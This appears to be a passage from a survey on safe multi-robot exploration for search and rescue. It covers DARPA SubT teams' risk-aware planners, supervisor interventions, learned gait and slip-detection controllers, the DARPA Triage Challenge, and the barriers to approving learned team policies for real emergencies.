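CERBERUS sent four walking robots into the course. Two of them tried to retrace their earlier routes, but new obstacles blocked the way. Only the supervisor could cancel this manoeuvre. One robot was within radio range, so he cancelled its manoeuvre and sent it to explore elsewhere. The other had no radio link and stayed stuck for the rest of the run, and the supervisor did not realise it was still working.

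The rule for retracing a route depended on a path staying open after a robot had used it. A simulated rescue robot that plans its return from an outdated map has the same weakness.

MARBLE used two walking robots and two wheeled ones. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robots avoided collisions throughout the hour. A wheeled robot had a hardware failure after 37 minutes, and three minutes later a walking robot slipped on a rock, fell, and lost track of its position.

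The losses these three teams describe came mainly from falls, blocked routes and hardware faults. A safety constraint that counts only collisions in training would miss most of these losses. A more useful constraint for a rescue team would also count falls and robots that cannot regain contact.

### Risk maps and cautious planners

CoSTAR's ground robots built maps of terrain risk. For each place, the software estimated the danger of hitting something, tipping over, losing grip or stepping off an edge. It then combined these estimates using *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst outcomes:

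$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid R\text{ is in the worst fraction }\alpha\text{ of outcomes}\big].$$

Suppose crossing a slab does 10 units of damage in 5 cases out of 100 and none in the others. The average damage is 0.5, but the average over the worst 10 cases is 5, and over the worst 5 cases it is 10. A planner that averages over a smaller fraction $\alpha$ of the worst cases is therefore more cautious. This measure gives more weight to rare accidents than an average-cost constraint does, but unlike a hard constraint, it does not rule them out.

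One planner chose a low-risk route for longer distances. A second planned the next few movements, subject to limits on obstacles, tilt and what the robot could physically do. If a robot got stuck, recovery rules could clear its local map or raise its risk limit. Raising the limit makes sense when the alternative is to abandon the robot.

CERBERUS also used two planners. An exploration planner proposed routes into new areas, and a more cautious navigation planner checked whether the robot could walk them, much as a shield checks a policy's actions. In one corridor, the exploration planner proposed a route between two traffic cones, and the navigation planner correctly rejected it because the robot would not fit. The navigation planner did not pass the rejection back, so the exploration planner kept proposing the same route, which slowed the search.

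A correct plan can also fail if the robot follows it too late. Delays of up to half a second between planning a path and following it helped trap one CERBERUS robot against a scaffolding pole for about 20 seconds.

MARBLE used conservative estimates of its robots' width and height, which kept them out of tight spaces. Because of these estimates, slippery ground and downward stairs, the robots never reached the areas containing 15 of the 40 objects. When two robots met, the lower-priority one waited for the other to pass, which prevented collisions and deadlocks.

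### When to return to radio range

A robot that finds a survivor must report the find before rescuers can act on it. CERBERUS's supervisor limited how long each robot could explore out of contact before turning back, to between 5 and 13 minutes in the final. With the return journey, a trip could take twice as long as the limit. Tranzatto and colleagues believe that these short trips worked better than long ones, although they gave the supervisor more to do.

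In its second preliminary run, the CERBERUS team kept every robot within radio range because it wanted them all intact for the final. The robots explored less than they had the day before, and the team's score fell from 7 to 6. DARPA had rearranged the course between the two runs, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the restriction.

Each MARBLE robot went back towards radio range once it had three unreported finds, or after five minutes of exploring with at least one. This rule limits how much information is lost if a robot falls. It might have turned CoSTAR's four-legged robot around sooner, but that robot fell only 80 seconds after losing contact and might not have made it back in time.

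One of CoSTAR's drones monitored whether it had enough battery to return, and its threshold for turning back was 40% charge. That threshold alone would leave too little charge for the return if a drone had flown straight out. CoSTAR's drone also landed automatically if it could no longer estimate its position.

### What one supervisor can do

The supervisor could correct a robot's mistakes only while the radio link worked. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes how CSIRO Data61's operator could steer a robot directly, set waypoints, direct its exploration or leave it fully autonomous.

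MARBLE's human supervisor took direct control of robots five times, for a total of 18 minutes. Two of these interventions, in a narrow cave passage and a foggy tunnel, led to 8 of the team's 18 points. An attempt to steer a robot down some stairs failed because the communication link kept dropping out. Human control therefore improved the search as well as protecting the robots, but it was least reliable where communication was poor.

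CERBERUS also needed a safety pilot, who landed its drone by hand after it began to explore the space above the starting area instead of the course. The drone did this because the team had no way to mark that space as off limits in three dimensions.

Too many messages can overload a supervisor. One CERBERUS robot sent 30 gas reports in five minutes because the team had set its detection threshold too low. The supervisor had to check them while directing the other robots, and the team scored no points between minutes 15 and 33.

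Ginting, Otsu and colleagues (2024), in *Capability-aware Task Allocation and Team Formation Analysis for Cooperative Exploration*, calculated when a supervisor's attention is most useful. Their model treats the map, the robots and the radio coverage as one decision problem, and allows the supervisor to guide only one robot at a time. They tested it in a simulated two-floor building with one wheeled and one walking robot:

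| Policy | Objects found, out of 4 | Robots lost, out of 2 | Mission time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision when useful | 3.58 | 0.59 | 8.15 |
| Constant supervision | 3.58 | 0.59 | 16.57 |
| No supervision | 2.46 | 1.68 | 24.23 |

Supervision was most useful near hazards such as stairs, which the wheeled robot could rarely cross. Supervising every movement saved no more robots and took twice as long. The simulation set no separate limit on losses, but it assumed that a failed robot stayed out of action. The policy avoided losing robots because a broken robot could find nothing more.

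### Where the teams used learning

CERBERUS trained its walking controller by reinforcement learning in simulation. The team varied the ground, its friction and the robot's mass, and sometimes corrupted the terrain map so that the robot would learn not to rely on the map when it was wrong. The same controller handled every part of the course. The navigation planner used learned estimates of how difficult each movement would be, so robots walked around high rails where they could. Tranzatto and colleagues report that CSIRO Data61 used reinforcement learning to get tracked robots through narrow gaps.

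CoSTAR trained a model to predict slips by its four-legged robots shortly before they happened. To create the training examples, an algorithm picked out unusual moments in recordings of the robots' joints and forces, and people marked which ones were slips. When the predicted chance of a slip exceeds 50%, the robot switches to a safer gait, such as crawling, for the next 60 seconds. A false alarm slows the robot somewhat, but if the model misses a slip, the robot is no worse off than it would have been without the model.

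The competition gives no direct evidence for or against methods such as MACPO in rescue work, because none of these systems used a joint policy trained under cost limits. Each CERBERUS robot acted only on its own data and the supervisor's commands. MARBLE's robots exchanged maps and goals, but chose what to do next by adding up weights for the importance of each objective. CoSTAR's robots searched for good plans during the mission.

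### From tunnels to casualties

Later trials have given robots broader tasks. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a drone and ground robots over distances of up to a kilometre. A person describes the mission in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a plan. The drone maps the area from above and can carry messages between robots that are out of radio range by flying from one to another. The system can run several ground robots, but it does not coordinate them. It also depends on satellite positioning, which does not work underground.

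DARPA's more recent Triage Challenge tested whether robots could help medics find and assess casualties. Its final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. Herschbach (2026), in *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, reports that the University of Maryland won with drones that searched open ground and three four-legged robots that looked inside buildings and under vehicles.

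About 500 volunteers played the casualties, and DARPA compared the robot-assisted teams with two medics working without robots. RoboScout and its medics found every casualty DARPA had placed, while the unassisted medics found about half, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026). This comparison is more useful to a rescue service than a count of objects found in a tunnel. However, it measures the combined performance of robots and people, and RoboScout controlled its robots manually for almost 40% of each run.

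To protect casualties, the rules also required ground robots to stay at least 2 metres away from them and drones at least 6 metres away, according to TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. A run-time filter could enforce such a distance as a hard constraint, provided the robot had already detected the person.

RoboScout had practised earlier in 2026 on a staged 13-vehicle pile-up in Virginia. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes how two drones and three four-legged robots searched the scene for ten minutes before two medics went in. The medics could already see the casualties' locations and likely injuries on their tablets.

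### Real emergencies

Responders have used robots in real disasters for more than two decades, including at the World Trade Center in 2001 and later at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Cladera and colleagues also mention a team of robots that assessed damage to historic buildings after earthquakes in Italy and Japan.

*Lessons from the Field* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the German Rescue Robotics Center, describes a more recent case. Their task force used robots during an industrial emergency and helped prevent further damage. The mission shows that robots can be useful to responders, but we cannot tell from one success how often such missions fail, or whether a team with a learned joint policy would have done better.

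According to the same work, research robots can increasingly explore an area or handle objects with only light supervision, while the commercial robots that rescue services can buy offer much less autonomy. A rescue service would need these functions on equipment it can maintain before it could consider a learned policy for the whole team.

### Why learned team policies are hard to introduce

Real disasters are rare and hard to study. According to TecnoAndroid, Jeremy Pamplin, manager of DARPA's Triage Challenge, regards every mass-casualty event as unique because it is unpredictable. Injured people also cannot give consent in advance. Researchers cannot compare two teams under the same conditions in a collapsed building, because they cannot restore the rubble and the victims after the first team's attempt.

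Exercises can be repeated, but not often enough to show that serious failures are rare. Team CoSTAR carried out more than 150 field tests at 27 sites. Even if one unchanged system had completed 150 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2% per mission. The actual tests give a weaker bound because the team kept changing its robots and software.

Extensive testing can also miss a hazard. CERBERUS spent 86 days testing at 15 sites, yet its rule for retracing a route still failed when an obstacle blocked the way. A policy trained in simulation could have the same gap if its designers never simulated a path that closes behind the robot. The policy would also have to handle the loss of robots, since three of CoSTAR's five stopped during the team's best run.

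Robot teams are also harder to approve for rescue work than for warehouses, because a rescue service cannot document and test its site in advance. It would need an agreed set of test sites and failures, including lost radio contact and blocked exits, with separate limits on harm to people and damage to robots. A competition score that counts only finds cannot be used for approval because it does not measure harm or damage.

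Liability for an injury would also be harder to settle when several robots follow a joint policy than when a supervisor steers one robot. Investigators can examine the supervisor's decision, but an injury under a joint policy could result from the training, a teammate's movement, a lost message or the commander's choice to use the system. Rescue services could reduce this uncertainty by giving learning a narrower role at first, as CoSTAR did with its slip detector, and keeping a separate limit on how close any robot may come to a person.
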